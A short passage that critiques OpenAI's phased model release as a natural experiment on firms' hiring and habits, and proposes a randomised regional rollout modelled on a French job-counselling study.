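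The phases were only days apart, which is too short for people to change their habits or for firms to change whom they hire. The first organisations were also not a random sample, so differences between them and other organisations may have had causes other than early access. OpenAI could have learned more by giving access to a random 10% of firms in some regions and 90% in others for several months, and measuring results among firms without access too. The French government used this kind of design to study job counselling. After a general release, few firms without access remain for comparison, and rival companies' new models affect the same outcomes.
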